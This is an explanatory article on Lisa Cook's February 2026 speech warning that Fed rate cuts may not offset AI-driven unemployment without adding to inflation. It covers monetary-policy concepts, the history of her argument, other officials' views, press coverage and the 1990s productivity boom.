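# Lisa Cook's February 2026 warning that interest-rate cuts may not offset AI unemployment

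## The speech, the economy it described and the terms it used

On February 24, 2026, Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could raise unemployment even while the economy grew. The Fed usually responds to rising unemployment by lowering interest rates. Cook said lower rates might not help in this case without also adding to inflation, and that education or workforce programs might do more. In the published text, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), she qualified almost every step of the warning with "may" or "could" and added that it was too soon to see AI's effects in economy-wide figures.

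Cook spoke in Washington on the last day of the economic policy conference of the National Association for Business Economics (NABE). NABE had invited speakers on AI, demographic change and geopolitical tension, including Christopher Waller, another Fed governor; Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Pierre Yared, acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

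Ging Cee Ng, a senior data science manager at Meta and formerly Cook's student and research assistant, was also on the panel. According to CoStar's *Economists review nation’s fiscal health and the challenges facing AI expansion* (2026), Ng said that a first prototype of a new product now takes far less time to build, but that fitting it into a company's existing code is slow work with no clear end. Cook gave only first names for the moderator, Jared, and the remaining panelist, a former colleague named Michael. NABE's speaker list has two Michaels: Michael Schwarz, chief economist of Microsoft, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

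### Cook and the attempt to remove her

Before joining the Fed, Cook studied the economics of innovation for two decades and used machine learning in her research. President Joe Biden nominated her to the Fed's Board of Governors, and she took office on May 23, 2022, the first Black woman to serve on it. She has spoken about AI regularly as a governor. Axios' *Top Fed official sees "cautious optimism" in economic impact of AI* (2023) described her September 2023 speech in Toronto as the first detailed one by a top Fed official on how AI might affect the economy as a whole. In July 2025 Cook called AI the next "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention, such as electric power, that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

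When Cook gave the February speech, the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether she could keep her seat. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause"; Cook's term runs to 2038 (Mayer Brown, 2026). On August 25, 2025, President Donald Trump said that he had fired her for mortgage fraud. *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports the allegation that in June and July 2021 she claimed two properties, one in Michigan and one in Georgia, as her primary residence, which can get a borrower a lower rate and a smaller down payment. Cook denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor had charged her with a crime when the Court ruled.

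She sued, and the lower courts let her stay in office during the case. The Supreme Court heard argument on January 21, 2026, five weeks before the NABE conference. On June 29 it ruled 5–4 that she could stay while the case continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's position would turn the "for cause" rule into "little more than at-will employment". In a footnote, he left Trump free to try again to remove her after giving her proper notice and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would count as cause.

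Trump tried again in August, when the White House wrote to Cook inviting her response. In October, PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026) reported, he set up a committee of inquiry and called her to a hearing on November 5. The committee consists of Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, and two other people he chose for government posts. The White House later moved the hearing to December 14, according to a CNBC report relayed by EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, answered in mid-November that she would not attend under the existing rules. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes his letter as calling the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The Justice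 Department and Cook's lawyers have jointly asked the trial judge to put her lawsuit on hold, and she was still a governor in early December 2026.

Trump wants large interest-rate cuts, and Cook says he is trying to remove her because she would not give in to political pressure over rates. Sherman notes that her departure could also give his appointees a majority on the Board. Cook mentioned none of this in her February remarks.

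### How interest rates reach jobs

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets U.S. interest-rate policy by choosing a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. Economists often call the federal funds rate the policy rate. The committee's twelve voting members are the Fed's seven governors and five of its regional bank presidents.

A cut in the policy rate reaches the job market in stages. Banks can fund themselves more cheaply, so loans to households and businesses tend to become cheaper too. Some families then buy a house or a car that they would have put off, and some firms build or buy equipment. The sellers hire more staff to fill the extra orders. A rise in the rate has the opposite effect. The process takes many months, and the FOMC cannot aim it at one town or one occupation. Economists call this demand-side policy because it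 works by changing total spending, and it does not directly teach workers new skills.

Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, called the dual mandate. The FOMC defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). In an ordinary recession, people lose jobs, businesses struggle to sell their goods and inflation slows, so the FOMC can cut rates to serve both goals with little risk. The decision is harder when unemployment and inflation are both too high, because a cut that helps reduce unemployment also adds to inflation.

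How much an interest-rate cut can raise employment depends on slack, meaning idle workers and capacity that employers could use without pushing up inflation. Not everyone out of work is slack in this sense. If a photo shop lays off a print technician because families are spending less in a recession, her unemployment is cyclical. When cheaper credit revives spending, the orders come back and so does her job. If the shop lays her off in a healthy economy because families now keep their pictures on their phones, her unemployment is structural. Customers have money to spend, but the shop still has no work for her, and the employers who are hiring want nurses or electricians. She may have to retrain or move before she works again. Government statisticians count her as unemployed in both cases, so the FOMC cannot tell from the headline rate alone which kind of unemployment it faces.

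Even a healthy economy has some unemployment, because people are always between jobs and some lack the skills employers want. The natural rate of unemployment, written *u\**, is the rate at which the labor market pushes inflation neither up nor down. Slack in the labor market is roughly the actual unemployment rate minus *u\**. If unemployment is 5 percent and *u\** is 4 percent, more spending could put about one in a hundred workers back to work. More structural unemployment raises *u\**, and if *u\** were also 5 percent, there would be no slack for more spending to reduce. Economists can't observe *u\**, so they estimate it from how wages, prices and unemployment have moved together in the past.

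The neutral rate of interest, *r\**, is a similar benchmark for the FOMC's policy rate. Cook defined it as the level of interest rates that is "noninflationary and consistent with maximum employment". Economists also have to estimate this rate, and they usually state it after subtracting inflation. A policy rate above neutral slows spending, and one below neutral speeds it up. If *r\** rises and the FOMC leaves its rate unchanged, policy becomes looser.

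In her speech, Cook mentioned slack, demand-side policy and the neutral rate, but not cyclical or structural unemployment or the natural rate. The word "structural" comes from Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*, which explained her warning as a case of underlying unemployment rising "on a structural basis". That reading is fair, because she said that in an AI productivity boom a rise in unemployment "may not indicate increased slack". By the definitions above, if unemployment rises without an increase in slack, the natural rate has risen.

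### The economy in February 2026

Unemployment stood at 4.3 percent on the day of the speech, and Cook called that low. Three weeks earlier, she had told the Economic Club of Miami that the average over the fifty years before the pandemic was 6.2 percent (Cook, 2026, *Economic Outlook*). Layoffs were low, new claims for unemployment benefits had held steady for several years, and there was just under one vacancy for every unemployed person.

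Hiring was still weak. Employers had added only 50,000 jobs a month in November and December, after federal job cuts caused a fall in total employment in October. A week before Cook's NABE speech, Michael Barr, another Fed governor, said that job creation and labor force growth had both been near zero over 2025 (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). He also judged unemployment to be about where many economists put its long-run level, which would mean there was little slack to begin with.

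The economy was also growing quickly. Output had risen at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the latest figure Cook had in Miami, though she put growth for the whole year at only a little over 2 percent. She attributed the state of the job market to more ordinary causes than AI, although fast growth with hardly any new jobs resembled the AI economy she would describe three weeks later. Immigration policy and an aging population had reduced the number of available workers, and employers' demand for workers had eased by about the same amount, so unemployment had barely moved. She did not see the low unemployment rate as a sign of strength, since it had little to do with strong demand for workers, and she thought the lack of movement left the job market vulnerable to a shock. Unemployment among young people and among Black workers had already risen since the previous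 spring, and the share of workers in part-time jobs for economic reasons had jumped at the end of the year.

Inflation was above the 2 percent target, with PCE prices up an estimated 2.9 percent over the twelve months to December, or 3 percent excluding food and energy. Cook said that progress toward the target had "essentially stalled in 2025". She attributed this mainly to tariffs, which had raised the prices of goods while inflation in housing and other services continued to ease. In principle, a tariff raises prices once and then stops adding to inflation. But she worried that after nearly five years of above-target inflation, people might start to expect it to continue.

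The FOMC had lowered the policy rate three times in late 2025. At its January meeting it held the rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, and Cook supported the decision because she saw more risk of high inflation than of a weak job market. Subtracting inflation of 2.9 percent leaves a real rate of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 percent. Whether that rate was slowing or stimulating the economy depends on *r\**, which Cook would discuss further at the NABE conference.

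The Miami speech also contains an early version of the reasoning Cook later applied to AI. Americans were telling pollsters they felt bad about an economy that looked solid in the data, and she traced this to four causes, including uncertainty about what AI would do to jobs. She took the complaints seriously but said they did not point to slack "that we can tackle with our typical demand-side monetary policy". The Fed could help most, she said, by getting inflation back to target.

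### The order of the speech

Cook began the February 24 remarks with what AI might achieve. She drew on the economist Paul Romer, whose theory of growth rests on the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. She said AI speeds up the creation of ideas and gives many more people tools that once belonged to experts, and that some of these people will become inventors or start companies. She also said AI will create occupations that nobody can yet name, citing as precedent research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940.

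She then turned to the people who would have to change jobs. "We appear to be approaching the most significant reorganization of work in generations," she said, and repeated a concern from Miami that old jobs may disappear before new ones arrive. If that happened, unemployment might rise and some people might stop looking for work. She saw the first signs in weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent college graduates, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far or how fast the change would go.

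She then turned to monetary policy, warning that rate cuts may not offset unemployment caused by AI and discussing the neutral rate. Companies were investing heavily in data centers and chips even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past twenty years, and that spending may have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level. The neutral rate could later fall once the productivity gains were more fully realized, or if AI shifted a larger share of income to people who were already well off. She closed by asking the business economists in the room to help employers and policymakers follow these changes as they happened.

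## Cook's argument that rate cuts may not offset AI unemployment

Cook gave this argument one paragraph of five sentences. She was speaking to economists, who could supply the missing reasoning for themselves. Written out in full and in its strongest form, Cook's argument has five steps:

1. AI raises labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Businesses can produce more without hiring, or produce the same amount with fewer people, so the economy can keep growing while employment stalls.
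2. Unemployment rises. Some workers lose their jobs because AI can do their tasks, and some graduates find that employers no longer hire beginners for the work they trained for. New jobs may come, but they come later and many need other skills.
3. More spending would not put these people back to work. Customers are already spending freely, and companies are pouring money into data centers and chips. The employers who still have vacancies can't fill them with the workers AI has displaced. In Cook's words, the rise in unemployment "may not indicate increased slack".
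4. If the FOMC cuts interest rates anyway, households and businesses try to buy more than the available workers can produce. Employers bid up wages for the people they were already short of, and then they raise prices.
5. The FOMC has to choose between its two goals. It can leave rates alone and accept higher unemployment, or cut them and accept higher inflation. Education and workforce programs might do better, because they can prepare people for the jobs that exist.

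Cook's warning about rate cuts depends mainly on her claim about slack, that displaced workers could not readily fill the jobs that more spending would create. She offered this as a possibility and gave no evidence for it in the speech. Productivity gains on their own tend to lower inflation, because each unit of output takes less labor, and lower inflation would normally make it easier for the FOMC to cut rates.

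### Why growth might not bring unemployment down

Growth and unemployment usually move in opposite directions, because businesses need people to make what they sell. The economist Arthur Okun measured this pattern in 1962, and it is known as Okun's law, although it is only a statistical regularity. The San Francisco Fed's *Interpreting Deviations from Okun's Law* (2014) gives the usual rule of thumb that unemployment rises by about 1 percentage point when output grows 2 points more slowly than its trend.

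A productivity boom can break the pattern, because growth in output equals growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour. If output grows by 3 percent in a year when AI raises output per hour by 4 percent, hours worked fall by about 1 percent. Unemployment then rises even though output is growing, unless employers shorten the working week or people stop looking for jobs.

In Cook's scenario, unemployment would rise without a fall in output, which would make the FOMC's job harder. When output weakens and unemployment rises together, the committee can be fairly sure that people are spending too little, and it knows to cut rates.

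Something similar already seemed to be happening when she spoke. The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026) compared quarterly output growth since 1948 with the change in unemployment in the same quarter. Until mid-2022, an extra percentage point of annualized growth went with a fall of 0.067 percentage points in unemployment. From then until the third quarter of 2025, it went with a rise of 0.036 points.

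But employers take time to hire and lay people off, so unemployment in one quarter depends partly on growth in the previous quarter. When the Cleveland Fed added growth and unemployment changes from the two previous quarters to its calculation, the recent figures fell within the historical range. For example, weak growth in the first quarter of 2025 helped explain unemployment in the third quarter. On this evidence, AI was not needed to explain why unemployment rose while the economy grew through 2025.

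Fed economists had seen an apparent break in Okun's law before. In *Okun's Law and the Unemployment Surprise of 2009*, Daly and Hobijn (2010) described an economy much like the one in Cook's scenario, where strong productivity growth let firms lay off many workers while output held fairly steady. Later revisions to the statistics removed much of the surprise. In the fourth quarter of 2008, unemployment was 2.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and early estimates showed output per working-age person falling by less than 2 percent. The revised fall was almost 4 percent, close to what Okun's law would predict. Mary Daly, now president of the San Francisco Fed, co-wrote both the original paper and the 2014 correction.

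Revisions are less likely to remove the productivity growth of recent years. The Cleveland Fed averaged productivity growth over 25 quarters to smooth out jumps, and found that statisticians had later lowered only about one in ten of their first estimates of that average. The latest average was 2.3 percent a year, much higher than growth in the second half of the 2010s but only slightly above the long-run average of 2.2 percent. Cook's scenario was a forecast of what could happen if AI had a much larger effect, and she did not say that Okun's law had failed.

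### How a rate cut could add to inflation

The fourth step of the argument relies on the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. A. W. Phillips, an economist from New Zealand, described it in 1958 using British data on wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. As Brookings' *The Hutchins Center Explains the Phillips Curve* recounts, later economists added two things to his version: the inflation that people expect, and a natural rate of unemployment that can change. A simple modern form is:

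inflation = expected inflation − *b* × (*u* − *u\**)

Here *u* is the unemployment rate, *u\** is the natural rate and *b* is a number economists estimate from past data. When the FOMC pushes unemployment below the natural rate, inflation is higher than expected.

Suppose that AI raises the natural rate of unemployment from 4.3 to 5.3 percent, and the FOMC cuts interest rates until unemployment is back at 4.3 percent. Johns Hopkins economist Laurence Ball estimated *b* at about 0.28 for 2001 to 2019, which implies that inflation would exceed expectations by roughly 0.3 percentage points. This effect is modest, consistent with the St. Louis Fed's *What Is the Phillips Curve (and Why Has It Flattened)?*, whose title refers to the weakening relationship between inflation and unemployment. Someone who cares a lot about unemployment might accept that much extra inflation to reduce it.

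The extra inflation grows if the FOMC keeps accepting it, because people come to expect it and build it into wages and prices. The next year's inflation then starts from a higher level. A weak relationship between unemployment and inflation also makes the increase hard to reverse. If *b* is 0.28 and expectations do not fall on their own, lowering inflation by 1 point requires unemployment about 3.6 points above the natural rate. Cook had raised a concern about expectations in her Miami remarks, so she had reason to worry about even a small increase in inflation.

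The Fed has made a mistake of this kind before. During the Great Inflation, from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, its estimates of the natural rate of unemployment were well below the ones economists now make for those years. In a 2018 speech as Fed chair, quoted by the economics blog MishTalk, Jerome Powell faulted the committee for relying too heavily on those uncertain estimates and paying too little attention to rising inflation expectations.

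### A worked example

A policy rule shows how much depends on the natural rate. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) lists several such rules, which are formulas that turn a few economic figures into a suggested interest rate. FOMC members consult them regularly but do not follow any of them strictly. One, the "balanced-approach" rule, is:

policy rate = *r\** + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (*u\** − *u*)

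The first two terms give a neutral policy rate. The third raises the rate when inflation is above 2 percent, and the last lowers it by 2 percentage points for each percentage point that unemployment is above the natural rate.

If the neutral rate is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent, and unemployment and the natural rate are both 4.3 percent, the rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0, or 4.5 percent. The table shows the result for three values of the natural rate if unemployment rises to 5.3 percent, with inflation and the neutral rate unchanged. It also shows the older Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, which is the same except that it gives unemployment half as much weight. The numbers are illustrative and are not Cook's.

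| Unemployment | Natural rate (*u\**) | Balanced-approach rule | Taylor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5.3% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 5.3% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

If the natural rate of unemployment has stayed at 4.3 percent, all the new unemployment is slack and the balanced-approach rule implies a cut of 2 percentage points. If the natural rate has risen as much as unemployment, the rule implies no cut, even with the same unemployment, inflation and neutral interest rates. If AI also raised the neutral rate, which Cook thought possible in the short run, the interest rate implied by the rule would rise by the same amount.

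AI unemployment could be partly slack. If half of the extra percentage point of unemployment were slack, the balanced-approach rule would still call for a rate cut of 1 percentage point. This is consistent with Cook's statement that monetary policy still had a role.

Economists often write these rules with the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. The Federal Reserve uses Okun's law to replace it with the unemployment gap, because that gap better reflects its goal of maximum employment. The two gaps usually move closely together, but in Cook's scenario output would be at its potential while unemployment was one percentage point above the old natural rate. The FOMC would then cut rates too far unless it raised its estimate of the natural rate.

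One rule on the Fed's list, the "first-difference" rule, avoids the problem by leaving out both *u\** and *r\**. It starts from the previous quarter's policy rate, adds half of any inflation above 2 percent and subtracts the rise in unemployment over the past year. Starting from 4.5 percent, it gives 4.5 + 0.5 − 1, or 4 percent, whatever has caused the unemployment. But research cited by the Federal Reserve suggests that a rule of this kind often makes both employment and inflation more volatile than the other two do. The FOMC also can't use it to judge whether the half-point cut is a good idea, because a laid-off print technician counts the same in a recession and in a boom.

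The FOMC could misjudge the natural rate of unemployment, *u\**, in either direction. If it thinks *u\** is still 4.3 percent when it has risen to 5.3, the balanced-approach rule sets the policy rate 2 percentage points too low, and inflation rises. If it thinks *u\** has risen to 5.3 percent when it has not, the policy rate is 2 points too high, and people who could have had jobs stay out of work. Cook warned about the first mistake, but applying her argument too readily could lead to the second.

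The FOMC might also have to decide long before productivity figures could help. In the panel discussion after the speech, Cook said that AI's effects could take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics (Curran, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, Bloomberg). She added that the Fed's forecasts already included AI's possible effects on the neutral rate and the contribution of data-center investment to growth.

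Her estimate seems to conflict with the opening of the argument, "if AI continues to raise productivity", which assumes that AI has already begun to do so. Both can be true if the gains so far are too small or too scattered to see in national figures. Even so, layoffs could show up in the unemployment rate within months, while the productivity boom that is supposed to distinguish them from those in an ordinary downturn might remain hard to see for years.

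### How the argument took shape

Cook developed the parts of the argument separately over about eighteen months, and one of her earlier remarks suggests the opposite. Axios reported that she had already treated AI as both an opportunity for growth and a threat to workers in a 2023 speech in Toronto.

Cook (2024) gave her fullest account of how AI might put people out of work in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America’s Workers?*, a September 2024 speech at Ohio State University. She proposed three questions to ask about any occupation. How many of its tasks can AI do well enough? Does AI help the worker, as when it summarizes a doctor's patient interviews and leaves more time for diagnosis, or does it take over the most valuable tasks? If AI makes the work cheaper, how much more of it will customers buy?

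Her example for the last question was computer programming. If AI cuts the hours and price of a software project by 20 percent and customers respond by ordering 25 percent more projects, programmers work the same hours as before. Programmers gain work if customers order more than that, and some lose work if they order less. So higher productivity does not have to reduce employment, even in the occupations that use AI most. Cook also pointed out that companies could move affected staff into other roles and that new firms would create jobs. But she said that if businesses adopted AI quickly, the losses could also come quickly and fall on particular groups of workers.

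She drew no conclusion about interest rates from any of this. Unemployment had risen by nearly half a percentage point in a year, to 4.2 percent, and she had just supported a half-point rate cut. She attributed the rise mainly to weaker demand for workers and a growing supply of them. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds had risen by more than a point, and some recent graduates were having trouble finding suitable work. Cook attributed this to a cooler labor market and discussed it separately from AI. In February 2026 she again mentioned rising unemployment among recent graduates, but this time linked it to employers using AI for entry-level tasks.

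Five days after the Ohio State speech, she was more optimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity*, Cook (2024) argued that most jobs combine many tasks, some of them hard to automate, which made it "harder to imagine entire positions becoming redundant". She cited a New York Fed survey in which very few firms that had adopted AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months. She expected the productivity gains to come with "long and variable lags", a phrase economists use for the delayed effects of interest rates, and hoped they would help hold down inflation. But she also said that the labor market's adjustment to AI could affect maximum employment.

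In May 2025, Cook discussed how a productivity boom might change interest-rate policy. In *Opening Remarks on Productivity Dynamics* (Cook, 2025), she told a conference at Stanford's Hoover Institution that a rise in what the economy could produce made it less necessary to slow demand. During the recovery from the pandemic, for example, restaurants that could not find staff had switched to online ordering, and gains of this kind had helped bring inflation down without a recession. She said AI could produce a larger surge in productivity, which "could leave slack in the economy and the labor market" if it came too fast.

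Cook's May remark was nearly the reverse of what she said nine months later. If AI leaves slack, the FOMC can cut rates and put people back to work without adding to inflation. Whether there is slack depends on whether spending keeps up with what the economy can produce. In the earlier example, output grows by 3 percent while productivity grows by 4 percent. If the economy could have grown by 4 percent but people did not buy enough, the displaced workers are slack and a rate cut would help them. If those workers lacked the skills for other jobs and 3 percent was the most the economy could manage, cheaper credit would mostly raise prices, as in the case she described in February 2026. Both could happen in the same boom. Cook did not mention the May remark in her February text or explain why she now stressed the other possibility.

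Cook made two more parts of the argument in July 2025, in a speech to economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research. In *AI* (2025), she said that the technology could change the Fed's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, and that a successful response to job losses would be extremely important but "lies outside the mandate of monetary policy". She also thought AI could lower inflation in the long run by raising productivity, but could raise it in the meantime if businesses rushed to invest.

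In Miami on February 4, 2026, Cook said that "job destruction may precede job creation", and that the costs of AI investment might arrive before the benefits, which include productivity growth that does not add to inflation. For example, construction companies need electricians and concrete for a data center now, but the businesses that will use it may take years to become more efficient. Until they do, spending exceeds what the economy can supply. If many workers lose their jobs during that period, the FOMC faces rising unemployment when rate cuts are unusually likely to raise prices.

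In her NABE speech twenty days later, Cook combined these points and added explicitly that the Fed's usual response might not reduce AI unemployment without raising inflation.

### Raphael Bostic and the rest of the FOMC

Raphael Bostic, who was about to step down as president of the Atlanta Fed, made essentially the same argument as Cook in a Reuters interview published the same day. According to Business Recorder's *Bostic says Fed cannot offset possible rise in structural unemployment* (2026), which carried the interview, he said that employers might need fewer workers than before. This would raise the unemployment rate that the Fed should regard as full employment. If the change was structural, he said, the Fed should "lean into that truth" and set interest rates accordingly, without trying to push unemployment down artificially.

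Bostic was more direct than Cook about the natural rate of unemployment and its implications for policy. The median FOMC official put long-run unemployment at 4.2 percent, and the actual rate in January was 4.3 percent, so there was almost no slack even if AI had changed nothing. With inflation still above target, he concluded that interest rates did not need to fall much further, if at all. Cook made no such recommendation in her prepared remarks. Bostic feared that if the Fed treated a structural problem as a short-run one, both unemployment and inflation could get worse.

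He seems to have reached this view fairly recently. According to the brokerage XTB's summary of officials' remarks from autumn 2025, he said that AI often helped workers but could also replace them, which made retraining essential. He did not comment on monetary policy on that occasion.

Bostic told Reuters that the FOMC had made its three rate cuts in late 2025 because of signs of weakness in particular groups, including recent college graduates and African American workers. Cook cited the higher unemployment of recent graduates as evidence that the AI transition had begun. If AI was the main reason these graduates could not find work, then by her argument the cuts may have been a poor way to help them. The cuts were the right response only if at least some of their unemployment was ordinary slack. Neither official addressed which cause applied, and it would be hard to tell, since a young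 person who can't find a first job may be facing both problems.

Michael Barr had given a speech on AI and the labor market a week earlier. The *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for January 2026, the FOMC's most recent meeting, summarize the views of the governors and regional bank presidents without naming them. Several expected higher productivity growth to push inflation down. Several also said that businesses were cautious about hiring, partly because they did not know how AI would affect the labor market. Some warned that unemployment could rise sharply if demand for workers fell further. The minutes record no suggestion that AI might cause unemployment that rate cuts could not reduce without adding to inflation, so Cook's argument does not seem to have come up at the meeting.

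Two governors, Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran, voted to cut rates at that meeting. The officials who wanted lower rates said they were more concerned about a weak labor market than about persistent inflation. This usual argument for a rate cut assumes that lower rates would help the labor market.

### What Cook said and what the press reported

Several news reports made Cook's warning sound firmer than it was. Reuters opened its story by saying that AI "has triggered a generational shift" in the labor market, but Cook said that "we appear to be approaching" such a change. Reuters had some basis for its stronger wording, because she also said there was evidence that the transition had begun. In the same sentence, however, she said it was too soon to see the effects in the economy as a whole.

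Reuters kept Cook's "may not" in its first sentence but later wrote that the Fed "would not be able to react without risking higher inflation". It also quoted her last two sentences on the subject but replaced the words "While there is a role for monetary policy" with an ellipsis, so a reader could easily conclude that she wanted to leave the whole problem to schools and training programs.

Cook never asked for new powers or tools for the Fed, and the programs she mentioned belong to other parts of government. The headline of an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, *Fed’s Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit*, could give a different impression. The article also quotes a sentence that does not appear in her published speech. The sentence resembles her remarks about slack and inflation, but it describes the problem as "essentially structural change", a phrase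 she did not use in the text.

The Asia Business Daily's *Even If AI Pushes Unemployment Higher, the Fed May Not Cut Rates* presented Cook's doubt about whether cuts would work as a prediction about what the Fed would do, which she did not make. A committee facing the tradeoff she described might still cut rates and accept somewhat higher inflation, particularly if unemployment rose substantially.

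Curran's report for Bloomberg stayed closest to the speech, using "may not" in both the headline and the first sentence. Business Recorder's headline about Bostic says that the Fed "cannot" offset a rise in structural unemployment, but the article says that the Fed would not necessarily be able to.

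## The view that AI productivity allows lower interest rates

When Cook spoke, President Trump had already nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed Jerome Powell as Fed chair. Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, also expected AI to raise productivity, but he thought it would hold prices down, giving the FOMC room to cut rates. Yung's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* quotes a late-2025 opinion article in which Warsh wrote that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force". He told the Fed to discard its forecast of stagflation, the combination of high inflation and a stagnant economy. In February he called the AI boom "the most powerful wave of productivity growth in modern times", according to the property news site GlobeSt.

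Warsh argued for cuts on the grounds that the economy could grow faster without adding to inflation. He did not say that the job market needed help. Axios reported his view that the economy was "running about close to full employment". At his confirmation hearing, covered by MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy*, he said that new roles would emerge as technology changed the old ones. Waller, who voted for a cut in January, based his case mainly on weak hiring.

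Pringle (2026) noted in *A headache is already emerging for Kevin Warsh at the Fed* that the White House had wanted cuts for a year, and that Trump had made clear he would replace Powell only with someone more open to them. Trump often argued that prices were already cooling enough to allow lower rates. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, came closer to Warsh's view when he said in December 2025 that the AI boom was adding to growth while pushing inflation down. Stephen Miran, who led Trump's Council of Economic Advisers before joining the Fed's Board, voted with Waller in January. He too expected the economy's capacity to grow faster, but in a speech that month he attributed this to deregulation.

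### From higher productivity to lower rates

The argument starts with labor cost per unit, which rises by roughly pay growth minus productivity growth. Suppose a company raises pay by 4 percent in a year when its staff produce 1.5 percent more per hour. Each unit now costs about 2.5 percent more in labor, and the company will try to raise prices to cover the increase. If AI lifts the productivity gain to 3 percent, the same pay rise adds only about 1 percent to the labor cost of each unit. Warsh could therefore welcome higher wages, and he told an interviewer that "productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains".

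Suppose AI raises growth in the economy's productive capacity from 2 to 3 percent a year, and spending grows by 2.5 percent. If the FOMC still believes capacity is growing by 2 percent, it will think the economy is overheating and keep rates high, even though spending is falling behind capacity. Companies with goods they can't sell hold their prices down and hire fewer people than they otherwise would. High rates then reduce output and employment without being needed to control inflation. A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner makes this complaint in its title, *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth*.

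Leaving the policy rate unchanged as inflation falls would also tighten policy. With a policy rate of 3.6 percent and inflation of 2.9 percent, the real rate is 0.7 percent. If inflation falls by a point, the real rate rises to 1.7 percent. Under the balanced-approach rule, with a neutral rate of 1 percent and no slack, a fall in inflation from 3 to 2 percent lowers the suggested policy rate from 4.5 to 3 percent. If the boom also raised the neutral rate, the suggested rate would fall by less.

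Some people add that cheaper credit would speed up the boom, because companies borrow to pay for research and new equipment. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a May 2026 speech in Reykjavík, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem said this argument took faith that the technology would deliver and that interest rates would make much difference to investment in it. If a cut led lenders to expect more inflation, they might charge more for long-term loans, which would reduce investment. Cook's February remarks support his doubt about interest rates, since companies were already investing heavily in data centers when interest rates were high by recent standards.

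Musalem, who called himself an AI optimist, accepted the basic mechanism but disagreed about when to act on it. He wanted the FOMC to restrain spending while inflation was too high and cut later if productivity gains brought it down. Cutting first would mean relying on a productivity boom that might not happen. His staff put the probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth at only 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Labor productivity growth had slowed to 0.8 percent that quarter, after strong gains in mid-2025.

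The rule in the example also delays rate cuts, because it responds only after inflation has fallen. But delay does harm if the productivity boom is real, and the late 1990s are the main evidence that such a boom can be real.

### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

In the late summer of 1996, unemployment was just over 5 percent, below many economists' estimates of the natural rate. Several FOMC members expected inflation to pick up and wanted to raise the policy rate. Alan Greenspan, the Fed chair, opposed an increase.

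Official figures showed weak productivity growth, but Greenspan doubted them. Companies were buying many computers and reporting high profits, even though pay was rising and they were barely raising prices. That made sense only if each unit cost less to make, which meant workers were producing more per hour than the statistics recorded. Fed staff broke the figures down by industry and found that productivity in many service businesses had supposedly been falling for years, which he thought implausible. He also believed that workers were accepting smaller raises because they worried about losing their jobs to new technology.

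The committee left the rate at 5.25 percent that September. It raised the rate by a quarter point in March 1997 and then not again until June 1999. Later data supported Greenspan's judgment, as productivity growth roughly doubled from about 1.5 percent a year.

The table gives annual averages for unemployment and for core inflation, the rise in the consumer price index (CPI) excluding food and energy. The last column is the FOMC's policy rate at the end of each year.

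| Year | Unemployment | Core CPI inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.6% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 1996 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 5.25% |
| 1997 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 1998 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 4.75% |
| 1999 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 6.5% |

Unemployment fell by more than 1.5 percentage points over these years, and core inflation fell too. A committee that trusted the usual estimates might have prevented much of that fall in unemployment. With a natural rate of 5.5 percent, the balanced-approach rule would have added 2.6 percentage points to the suggested policy rate in 1999, even though core inflation was still falling. Warsh's supporters have good reason to cite this episode as a warning against underestimating what the economy can produce.

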